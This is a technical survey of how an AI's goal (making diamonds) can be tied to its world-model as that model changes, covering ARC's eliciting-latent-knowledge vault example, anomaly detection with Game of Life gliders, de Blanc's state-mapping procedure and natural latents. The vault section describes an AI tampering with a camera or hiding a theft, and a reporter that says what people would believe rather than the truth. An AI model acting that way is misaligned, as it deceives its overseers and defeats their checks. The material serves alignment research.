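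One commenter on Arbital's page found this worry about programmers unconvincing, because an agent could presumably work out what programmers were under its new physics by the same method it had first used to learn what a programmer was. The commenter thought the diamond example was so simple that people were tempted to write down a model of the world and point to diamond in it, which everyone already agreed would not work. This objection has some force against AIXI-atomic, whose engineers do that, but less against the other proposals, in which the agent learns its own model. The commenter accepted that getting an agent to care about things in the world at all is a real problem.

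### The diamond in the vault

Today's AI systems learn by adjusting billions of numbers in a neural network, and what they learn is not stored in a form designed for people to read. Instead of searching the network for a representation of carbon, an engineer might therefore train a second program to report, from the network's internal state, whether a diamond is present. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

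In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault monitored by a camera. Its predictor takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the swap or the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want a *reporter* that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

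The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers. This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and converts the result into human terms. For example, the predictor might store what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The translator would search those points for the diamond and then choose the matching phrase. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, and ignores the rest of the predictor's model.

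| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| The AI tampers clumsily with the camera, and people notice | No | No | No |
| The AI hides a theft so well that people cannot tell | No | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably. Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors on those cases, but the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers there, so no number of similar examples would separate them. Mistakes in the labels would make matters worse, because training would penalize the direct translator for correct answers but not the human simulator, which reproduces the mistakes. If training does produce a human simulator, the vault's AI can again do well by fooling people.

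Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already modelled the scene. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any proposal if they could invent a possible predictor that defeated it. Their invented predictors, like their model of human reasoning, were Bayesian networks, which are much tidier than anything engineers train. The counterexample therefore shows that simple, correctly labelled cases cannot guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a dishonest one.

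### Looking for gliders

ARC's next idea, from late 2022, resembles the proposal to define diamonds as the causes of diamond pictures, but it does not require anyone to read the model. When a diamond stays in its vault, all the cameras show consistent views of it that hardly change from frame to frame. The usual reason is that light keeps bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding this normal reason inside the predictor and checking whether it still applies in each new case. If a robber swaps the stone for a good fake between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason.

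ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simpler case. The Game of Life is an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. It is a convenient stand-in for diamond because it is a regular structure that anyone who knows the rules can recognise.

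The scientists in the example do not know the rules. They have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each detects whether its cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1 percent of steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 percent of steps, but the scientists see this a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like. They then train a model that reproduces the sensor data. The scientists do not know that the model fills a grid at random, with 10 percent of the cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would record.

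To find the glider in this model, ARC looks for a *heuristic argument*, a chain of reasoning that estimates how often something happens without proving it. The crudest argument treats all cells as independent. Starting from a density of 10 percent, it gives 5 percent after one step and about 0.75 percent after two, and the density keeps falling. It also treats the sensors as independent, so it cannot explain the pattern.

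A better argument adds a specific sequence of events. The random starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004 percent per cell. The chance that five given cells are all alive is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent, and a glider takes four forms as it moves. The cells ahead of it are probably empty. If so, a glider on the right diagonal will pass through A and reach B 100 steps later. This gives an estimated rate of about 0.004 percent, which is forty times the rate under independence and a little under half the rate the scientists observe. ARC calls this estimate "still not very good". It leaves out gliders that form later and underestimates the debris in their way.

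The argument can now serve as a detector. Whenever the sensors show the pattern, a program checks that the five cells appeared and that nothing got in the way. Nobody has to understand the argument to use it, which matters because the argument for a large neural network could be too long for anyone to read.

Other things can also set off the sensors in the right order. An "acorn", a small pattern that grows explosively, might do so on rare occasions. ARC supposes that gliders account for 99.99 percent of the correlation between the sensors, and acorns account for the rest. The scientists could require an argument to explain at least 99.9 percent of the correlation in the training data. They would then test each new case by looking for an argument that meets this standard without covering the case. An acorn fails the test because an argument that leaves out acorns still explains 99.99 percent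 of the correlation.

This test also rejects some genuine gliders. A "glider gun" is a pattern that repeatedly produces gliders. The argument covers only gliders that form by chance at the start, so the test flags a glider from a gun as an anomaly. ARC suggests looking for the *latest* common cause of the two sensors' firing, which would be the glider itself rather than whatever produced it. For a new case, the scientists would look for arguments that explain both the correlation in the training data and why each sensor fired this time. If even one of these arguments does not cover the new pattern as a whole, the sensors may have fired for separate reasons.

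But an argument can always be split up. The scientists could pick an irrelevant fact that is true of the new case but was rare in training. For example, four particular cells far from the sensors might all have been alive at the start, which happens in only 0.01 percent of grids. The scientists could then split the argument into one part for those grids and another for the rest. The second part explains nearly all the training data but does not cover the new case, so every new glider looks suspicious. ARC hoped to rule out such tricks through the structure of the arguments, but it had no exact definition of a heuristic argument. It wrote of the latest-common-cause proposal that "we're just not sure if it will work". No one trains a model in the example, and ARC suggested its experiment, with two sensors on a grid 100 cells wide, for other researchers to run.

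Even if the method worked perfectly, it would also conflict with the structural definition of diamond. According to ARC, if a robber replaced the diamond with a replica that was correct down to the position of each atom, the normal explanation would no longer apply. A diamond normally persists because its atoms are hard to dislodge, but here the robber dislodged all of them and put identical ones in their place. ARC says the same of an atomic copy of a strawberry, and even of a strawberry grown from a synthetic copy of the plant's genome. The author at first thought this was a bug but came to consider it the right behaviour, and no longer wanted to point an AI at "a particular configuration of atoms that behaves like a strawberry".

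This is reasonable for a guard, since the owner presumably wants the original stone back. But it could be disastrous for a diamond maximizer. If all its training examples were mined stones, the agent might treat every diamond it made as a fake.

### From finding diamonds to explaining networks

ARC has since concentrated on the earlier step of finding any explanation of a neural network at all. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes that an explanation should let an algorithm predict a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC illustrates the possible gain with an alarm that goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate the three probabilities in about three million test runs and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, while someone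 who knows nothing about the alarm's structure would need about 10¹⁸ runs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that is good enough to match sampling and not much longer than the network itself, but does not expect people to be able to read these explanations.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports some progress, an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple layered networks more efficiently than sampling does. The result holds on average over the possible settings of a network's weights. Trained networks have much more structure, and according to the post, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure to improve the estimates.

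Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the plan could succeed. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why. An explanation must therefore accept some facts as given. But an explanation that also accepts as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to will be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts to accept. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the group now intends to explain everything the network computes and to accept only facts about the data it receives, preferably simple ones. This makes it clearer which facts are acceptable, but it also makes the plan more ambitious, and ARC has not yet shown that it can be done for a realistic network.

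The plan to check whether a diamond is on camera for the normal reason has made little headway. According to the 2026 ARC post, it is "mostly on the back burner" and nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. Other researchers have tried practical versions without waiting for a theory. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained detectors on language models' internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from the training environment, so that people can investigate or discard them. Such a detector may be useful to a supervisor, but it shares the weakness that ARC found with glider guns: it can flag a case as unusual without establishing whether the diamond is there.

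Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, still believes that explanations of neural networks would help engineers define what they want in terms of what causes the regularities they observe, as in the glider example. ARC has not spent much time on this recently, he wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026), because the bottleneck will probably be finding the explanations at all. He thought it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50 percent likely that finding them is tractable. He put the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI at about 10 percent.

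## Translating the goal when the world-model is replaced

Suppose the engineers have found diamond in the agent's current world-model and connected the utility function to it. When the agent adopts a better model, they have to make the connection again, but this time they can use the old model's predictions of how diamonds behave to look for whatever behaves the same way in the new one. De Blanc developed a procedure based on this idea in a 2011 paper on ontological crises and tried it on a small example.

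### Matching two models by what they predict

The procedure applies to *finite-state models*. At each step the agent takes one of a fixed set of actions, the world enters one of a finite set of hidden states, and the agent receives one of a fixed set of percepts. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and the percept depends only on the state. Both can be partly random.

A few tables of probabilities specify such a model completely. If the model has n states, each action x has an n × n transition matrix, Tˣ. Column j gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action x in state j. A single output matrix, A, gives the probability of each percept in each state. Below, subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

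The utility function U gives a number to each old state. To score the new states, de Blanc looks for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The translated utility function, written U∘φ, gives a new state s the average score of its old counterparts:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σₜ φ(t, s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over the old states t, and φ(t, s) is the weight that the map gives to t as a translation of s.

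De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on what anyone had named their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should pair off their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should nearly do so. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, which translates old states into new ones and need not be a true inverse of φ. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. One can take a new state, translate it into the old model, use that model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should agree with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict the same percepts. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

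Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it equals Σ p log(p/q). It is zero if they are the same, and infinite if q gives no chance to something that p says can happen. De Blanc calculates it for each column and adds the results, treating each model's own matrix as the truth and the translated matrix as the approximation. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in both percept terms, so the matrices do not fit together. The terms above follow the paper's verbal description.)

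### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc sees a weaker case for stopping one square short, because the corridor is longer than expected, but any other answer would be strange. To find φ, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small improvements. This kind of search can get stuck at a map that no small change improves, and de Blanc's search found several of these. The best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last two columns apply it to de Blanc's goal and to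 a different one, standing on the third square.

| New square | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The translation preserves the original goal. It assigns a utility of 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other square, although nobody specified which squares were the ends.

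The match is rougher elsewhere. Moving left from the new fourth square takes the agent to the new third. To predict this with the old model, one translates the new fourth square into the old third and moves left to the old second. Translating back gives the new second square with a probability of 0.715 and the correct answer, the new third, with a probability of only 0.270. With natural logarithms, this one error adds about 1.3 to the total. De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds fairly well for the old squares, where each of the two in the middle returns to itself with a probability of about 0.85, but not for the new third square, which returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as the second or the fourth.

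The right end was easy to carry over because the agent can see it. Only one old square produces the percept "right end", so any map that failed to pair that square with the new right end would incur an infinite penalty. The engineers could even have written this as a sensor goal of receiving the percept "right end", which would have needed no translation.

The old corridor's third square is a better test, because it looks the same as its neighbour. It was both third from the left and next to the right end, but in the new corridor those are different squares. The map assigns full value to the new fourth square, which is next to the right end, and about half to the new third, which is two steps from either end. The new third square resembles two old squares about equally: the second, which was two steps from the right end, and the third, which was two steps from the left.

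The 0.496 is partial credit for a partial match, not a sign of doubt about position, since the agent knows exactly where it is when it stands on the new third square. This partial credit can change what the agent does. Neither action lets it stay on a middle square, so in the old corridor the best it could do was step onto the third square and off again, and the direction made no difference. If it adds up utility over time, it now has a reason to shuttle between the third and fourth squares, for an average of about 0.75 per step, instead of between the fourth and fifth, for 0.5.

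Diamond is more like the third square than the right end, because the agent must infer the bonds. If φ counts some material in the new model as half diamond, and the agent can make it with less than half the resources diamond requires, the agent will make that material and no diamond. Engineers who wanted only real diamond could require a state to match diamond with a weight of, say, 0.99 before it received any utility. They would then have to hope that the new model contained a match that close.

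De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped to "open" the subject. The method works only for finite-state models and is impractical for large ones. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, and φ needs a column for each. De Blanc left it to others to handle continuous quantities and models with time steps of different lengths, and to find maps efficiently between large models with internal structure. He also suggested that the agent could have a single model in which only some states have utilities, and generalise from those to the rest, instead of switching between models.

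### Deciding what still counts as carbon

An agent whose world-model treats atoms as indivisible recognizes only one kind of carbon, but after discovering neutrons it recognizes several. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The agent then has to decide whether a carbon-14 atom bonded to four other carbon atoms counts towards the total.

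The agent's old goal doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because the old model did not distinguish it from other carbon. "Any atom with six protons" and "an atom with six protons and six neutrons" are both reasonable successors to "carbon". The agent could learn carbon-14's half-life from more experiments, but not whether to value it. De Blanc's procedure would still produce a number, and φ would probably give carbon-14 nearly full weight because it behaves so much like other carbon. But that number measures how similarly the atoms behave, and the engineers may care about something else, such as whether the stone is safe to wear.

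A harder case is whether chimpanzees are persons. People's concern for persons came mostly from dealing with whole human minds. They have since learned that minds depend on parts, and that chimpanzees have many of the same parts, though they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack human grammar. Two people could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. If someone redefined "person" as a list of brain regions and abilities, their choice of list would decide the question, perhaps without their noticing. A rule for rebinding an AI's goal to a new world-model would decide similar questions about the AI's values, perhaps also without anyone noticing.

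The engineers of a diamond maximizer already know about neutrons, so they can decide in advance whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The bond-count definition includes it by allowing any number of neutrons. But the engineers cannot rule on distinctions that no physicist has yet drawn. They might let the agent rebind the goal automatically in clear cases, so that carbon-12 still counts, and have it refer doubtful cases to people, though somebody would still have to decide which cases are doubtful.

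### When nothing in the new model corresponds

De Blanc's map assigns every new state some old counterpart, even if none is suitable, because each column is a probability distribution and must add up to 1. The only sign of failure would be a poor overall score.

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that different kinds of ontology change need different treatment. The easiest cases have a *bridge law*, a statement that connects a term in one theory to a term in another. The molecular theory of heat, for example, connects the temperature of a gas to the motion of its molecules.

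Simple bridge laws fail when many different things can play the same role, a situation philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Pain is the usual example, since different brain states can produce it in different people and in chimpanzees. The same difficulty can arise for diamond within a world-model, where a list of atoms, a sum of waves and a one-line summary of a lattice can all represent the same stone. De Blanc's φ allows for this because it can map any number of new states to one old state. But the agent has to find them all, and Pärnpuu points out that an agent that knows of only one combination of genes behind an eye colour will not realise there are others to look for.

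Pärnpuu considers the hardest cases to be those where the two theories' concepts have no logical connection. He follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who said that the concepts of Newton's and Einstein's physics have no such connection. Yet physicists carried the concept of mass from one theory to the other without much trouble, and the two theories make almost identical predictions about objects moving at everyday speeds, including diamonds. A method that matches predictions, as de Blanc's does, doesn't require a logical connection between concepts, so it would have difficulty only where the predictions diverged.

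Sometimes the old concept refers to nothing. Pärnpuu calls goals built on such concepts "warrantless" and gives the example of finding the sister of someone who has none. In another example, medieval engineers who believe that witches cause disease build a machine to eradicate disease. They tell it to eliminate witches and to measure its success by how much disease remains. The machine kills the people it identifies as witches and eventually detects that this has no effect on disease. No bridge law leads from witches to bacteria, and Pärnpuu thinks replacing one with the other is hard to justify.

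This story combines two goals. If the machine's final goal is to reduce disease, learning about bacteria changes only its methods, because disease exists in both models. If its final goal is to eliminate witches, the new model contains nothing for it to eliminate. A map that matches things by the role they play might pair witches with bacteria, because each causes disease in its own model, and the machine would take up hygiene. It might also pair witches with the women whom the engineers called witches, because the percepts are the same, and the machine would go on killing them. The best response would be to recognise that the goal has no object and stop, but the engineers would have to provide for that separately.

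A diamond maximizer is unlikely to find that there was never any diamond, because its engineers can hold a stone in their hands, and any accurate model has to account for that stone somehow. This is an advantage of choosing a physical object as the goal.

### Carrying several candidates forward

When an old goal has more than one plausible successor, the agent could keep them all for a while. This is part of an approach called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal defined in one context to a more general one. The paper calls the underlying problem "model splintering", which occurs when the features or concepts shift as the world changes.

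Stuart Armstrong, one of the authors, explained the approach to Daniel Filan in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. He sees a continuum of cases, from a car that is obviously still a car after someone paints it a new colour to changes of ontology in which it is unclear what to do. Relativity changed the concept of energy slightly, but the new concept is plainly the single successor to the old one. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the neuroscientist's account of feeling hot or cold. Armstrong suspects that physics makes the problem look easier than it is, because its concepts tend to have one clear successor.

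Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of faces. The smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them, the others have "sad", and the AI earns a reward for the happy ones. While expression and word always go together, the AI has no need to distinguish them. Once it can change the words, it needs to do so, and it should produce at least two candidates for what the reward was about. In principle there are far more, since every curve of every letter is also a feature. According to Armstrong, the AI can learn from new, unlabelled data which distinctions are worth making. If it sees smiling faces marked "sad" but never half a letter, it needs to distinguish expression from word but doesn't need to divide letters into parts. For the diamond maximizer, carbon-14 would be data of this kind, because it has six protons like other carbon but a different weight.

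Armstrong thinks getting the right candidate onto the list is harder than choosing it afterwards. Asking a person to choose is a stopgap for today's weak systems. A more capable AI might combine the candidates conservatively, for example by adding their logarithms, so that it cannot make up for neglecting one by producing more of the other. Suppose the candidates are real diamonds and photographs of diamonds, and a unit of either takes the same resources to make. An agent that maximizes log(diamonds) + log(photographs) will spend half its resources on diamonds and half on unwanted photographs. An agent that maximized diamonds + photographs would instead make only whichever took even slightly fewer resources per unit.

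This works only if the candidates are compatible. Filan objected that a person's wish for a high bank balance could be extrapolated either as wanting it high forever, or as wanting it high until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length and low after that. From then on, the two goals are exact opposites and no compromise is possible. Armstrong agreed that strictly opposed values do not combine, and called conservative combination a placeholder for a fuller method. But he argued that such a reversal should show up in what people say or do, and that the AI should ignore it if it doesn't. He made the same argument about diamonds, saying that people's preferences were clear in the setting where they first collected diamonds, and that if nothing reversed there, there is no reason to expect a reversal later.

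This is a reasonable answer to the Bitcoin case, but it depends on a prior judgement about which extrapolations are strange. Filan repeatedly asked how to program that judgement. Armstrong did not claim to have the formula, but he suggested scoring each extrapolation for simplicity, for not reversing without cause, and for agreement with the preferences people want to have.

Armstrong has a general formalism that resembles de Blanc's. *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model by its features, its environments and a probability distribution. To compare two models, one translates between their features and checks whether the probabilities agree. For instance, a model of identical bouncing atoms reproduces the ideal gas law statistically, so moving from the law to this model is a pure refinement. If the atoms are of several types, the law may hold only approximately, in which case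 the agent has found an error in its old model as well as more detail. Armstrong told AXRP that the formalism can describe any change of ontology, but that he didn't know whether it was useful except as an aid to thought. It is so general that one can easily construct both examples in which extrapolation succeeds and examples in which it fails.

### Searching again, or never translating

Engineers could rerun their structural search for diamond on each new model instead of mapping the old model to the new one. Errors would not accumulate, because each search starts from the original description. With de Blanc's method, the second shift translates an already translated utility function, so a half-match can become a quarter-match. But the search might work when the new model rearranges familiar parts and fail when it introduces a new kind of part.

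The agent may need similar tools for its own purposes. *Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals* describes an AI that builds a second agent to protect it while it works. The AI would have to give this guard a firm grasp of the physical world and rules for coping with new physics, or the guard might stop protecting it after a discovery. An AI whose main goal is badly defined could therefore still have secondary goals that survive an ontology shift. The post suggests that designers might be able to make the main goal use the same well-defined concepts, but it offers no method and calls the idea "underdefined". A commenter asked how the AI would have acquired such rules.

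A more radical proposal is to state the goal in terms that never change. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel consider and reject giving each physical theory a map, much like de Blanc's, to a fixed ontology in which the agent's values are defined. They argue that a theory with such a map can briefly describe strange laws about the valued objects, such as a law that a basic constant of physics doubles if all paperclips are red. An agent that favours short descriptions would take such laws too seriously. The map would also make it easier for an imagined civilisation to deceive the agent by arranging its own universe to look, through the map, like the agent's.

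Kosoy and Appel propose to attach value to computations instead of physical states. The agent may change its mind about what matter is, but the list of possible programs and their outputs stays the same. The agent then needs to know which programs its universe is running, in the broad sense that physical events depend on their outputs. It works this out with the *bridge transform*. Suppose a program can output only 0 or 1, and the agent believes that a lamp will light with a probability of 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The difference is 0.7, so the agent can assign a probability of at most 0.3 to the program's not running. If the lamp behaved the same way in both cases, it would provide no evidence that the program was running. This reasoning requires the agent to treat the output as open in a way that ordinary probability cannot express, so the framework represents beliefs as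 sets of probability distributions, an approach Kosoy and Appel call infra-Bayesianism.

For a diamond maximizer, the engineers would choose a theory of physics in which they can define diamond. They could use classical physics and define diamond by its properties, or use an early form of quantum mechanics and define it by its molecular structure. Kosoy and Appel say neither is the only right choice, and the two definitions might pick out the same things in our universe but not in others. A history that contains diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that produces it under the chosen theory. If physicists discover something beneath quantum fields, the agent will look for the same computation in the new physics, so its goal will not need rewriting. The chosen theory will usually be incomplete, and Kosoy and Appel suggest leaving the gaps unspecified. They worked out the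 mathematics for cellular automata such as the Game of Life, but did not know how to handle theories that involve chance.

If the goal concerns computations, a computer that simulates a diamond in enough detail seems to satisfy it as well as a stone does, which is a problem for anyone who wants diamonds made of matter. AIXI-atomic had the opposite fault, because it gave no value to diamonds that it believed a computer was simulating. Engineers who wanted to exclude simulations would have to do so without referring to physical states.

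Kosoy and Appel were more troubled by another consequence, which they call the monotonicity principle. Their agents can never prefer that the universe run fewer computations, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. A diamond maximizer could accept this, since it has no reason to object to an extra diamond. But people can imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing, and the framework cannot represent that preference. About a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and reported little progress on the framework's open problems, but no new faults.

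*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* says that human preferences do not seem very different from a preference for diamonds. Instead of a theory of physics, they would depend on a "theory of people" that is implicit in the brain and that somebody would first have to write down.

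## Choosing concepts that other accurate models can express

De Blanc's corridor agent could carry over the goal of standing at the right end, but no square in the longer corridor clearly corresponded to the old third square. Engineers who can choose how to state a goal would do better to use concepts that any accurate new model must contain. If, as the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, different minds tend to converge on the same concepts, there should be many of these. Engineers would still need a way to identify them.

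Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a mathematical test for when an agent can be certain that another agent's model can express its concept. They start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's well-known point that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. In practice, people's concepts still seem to match well. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. The paper also cites signs that neural networks converge on similar representations. This evidence suggests a tendency to converge, but it doesn't guarantee that any two models will.

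### The theorem

Alice and Bob each have a model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of space or one region at two times. Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with Λᴮ, which may be very different from Λᴬ. The theorem requires two assumptions.

1. *Agreement*: the models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁, X₂ | Mᴮ), where Mᴬ and Mᴮ are the two models.
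2. *Mediation*: each agent's latent accounts for everything that the two parts reveal about each other. Once Bob knows Λᴮ, learning X₁ tells him nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A latent Λ satisfies *redundancy* if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

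Wentworth's *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a simple example. One artist draws random green and purple lines, copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to a second artist, who adds new purple lines at random. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures. Anyone can see them in either picture, and once you know them, you can learn nothing more about one picture from the purple lines in the other.

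According to the theorem, Alice can be sure that the value of Bob's latent Λᴮ determines the value of her latent Λᴬ, whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

To see why naturalness is enough, suppose we compute Λᴬ twice, once from X₁ and once from X₂. By redundancy, the two results are always equal. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent Λᴮ, so the two results are too. Results that are always equal can be independent given Λᴮ only if they don't vary once Λᴮ is fixed. Each value of Λᴮ therefore allows only one value of Λᴬ.

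The converse also holds. Bob may use any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂, including X₁ itself, because once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about X₂ from it. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, Λᴬ must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Λᴬ must also be a function of X₂ and therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

The argument that naturalness is enough doesn't require Alice's own latent to mediate. Any variable that can be determined from either part alone is a function of any latent that mediates between the parts, even if the variable leaves much of the connection between them unexplained. This suits a goal designer, who wants to carry over one property of a stone rather than everything about it. Requiring Alice's latent to mediate only rules out cases where the guarantee is empty, such as a "latent" that always equals 7. If Alice's and Bob's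 latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error, H(Λ | Xᵢ), is the average uncertainty about the latent for someone who has seen only one part. The mediation error is the amount of information that the parts still give about each other for someone who knows the latent. If Λ mediates with error ε_med, and each part reveals another variable Λ′ with error at most ε_red, then

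H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

### Coins and gases

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. At first, she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches because the flips are independent given the bias. The other variable is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Carol can calculate this from the first batch and can usually guess it from the second.

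Her average uncertainty when she sees only the second batch is about 0.058 bits. A rough calculation shows why it is so small. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the winner is in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This has about a 6 percent chance of happening, and her uncertainty is then about one bit. By the theorem, the bias determines the winner to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The 0.058 needs to be counted only once in a more careful proof, because the first batch reveals its own winner without error.

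The second batch is a good guide to the winner, but the winner is not a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because each shows roughly how biased the coin is, and the winner accounts for less than one bit of that. If Carol recorded the share of heads more finely, the second batch would be a worse guide to what she had recorded.

| What Carol records about the first batch | Uncertainty about the record after seeing only the second batch | Information the batches still share, given the record |
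|---|---|---|
| Whether heads or tails won | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| The share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| The share of heads, to the nearest hundredth | 2.8 bits | less than 0.1 bits |

Longer batches do not remove this trade-off, because they also reveal finer differences in bias. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that almost any small change in the probabilities destroys them. It also works out how small the two errors can be together when the variables follow normal distributions. Information theorists already knew of this tension. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) describes two older definitions of what a pair of variables has in common, which generally give different answers. One takes the largest variable that anyone could compute from either member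 of the pair alone, and the other takes the smallest variable that makes the pair independent once its value is known. An exact natural latent meets both definitions.

Temperature is a better example than the coin. In a sealed container of gas at equilibrium, any region with enough molecules gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. The temperature also mediates between regions. Once it is known, the details of one region give almost no information about another, because collisions amplify the slightest uncertainty about the molecules. According to Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update*, only conserved quantities such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction after a short time. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, provided that the observer starts with any uncertainty, so which concepts are useful depends on the physics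 of the gas and hardly at all on the design of the observer's mind.

### The lattice of a crystal

A diamond can illustrate Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, though they do not discuss crystals. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the positions of the atoms in two pieces from opposite ends of a flawless stone, each piece containing a few thousand atoms. The candidate latent is the lattice's type, spacing and orientation. All three can be determined fairly precisely from either piece. The atoms also vibrate, but once the lattice is known, the vibrations at one end of the stone give almost no information about those at the other.

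The lattice alone does not quite mediate between the pieces, because they also share a temperature, which affects how widely the atoms vibrate, and probably contain similar amounts of nitrogen. The natural latent therefore includes all of these. But the lattice type, which the diamond maximizer needs, can be determined from any one piece, so it carries over to other accurate models whatever else the latent includes.

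A missing atom does little harm, because it could never have been inferred from the other piece. A grain boundary, where two crystals with different orientations meet, does more. If it runs between the pieces, the direction of the rows of atoms in one can't be inferred from the other. Strain causes a different problem, because the spacing in a bent stone changes gradually from place to place. If one piece is stretched, its neighbour probably is too, so the average lattice no longer accounts for everything that can be inferred about one piece from the other. Sound waves long enough to span the stone have a similar, weaker effect. In all these cases the lattice type usually survives, because each piece still contains carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron. Engineers should therefore define the goal by lattice type, without specifying the exact spacing or orientation.

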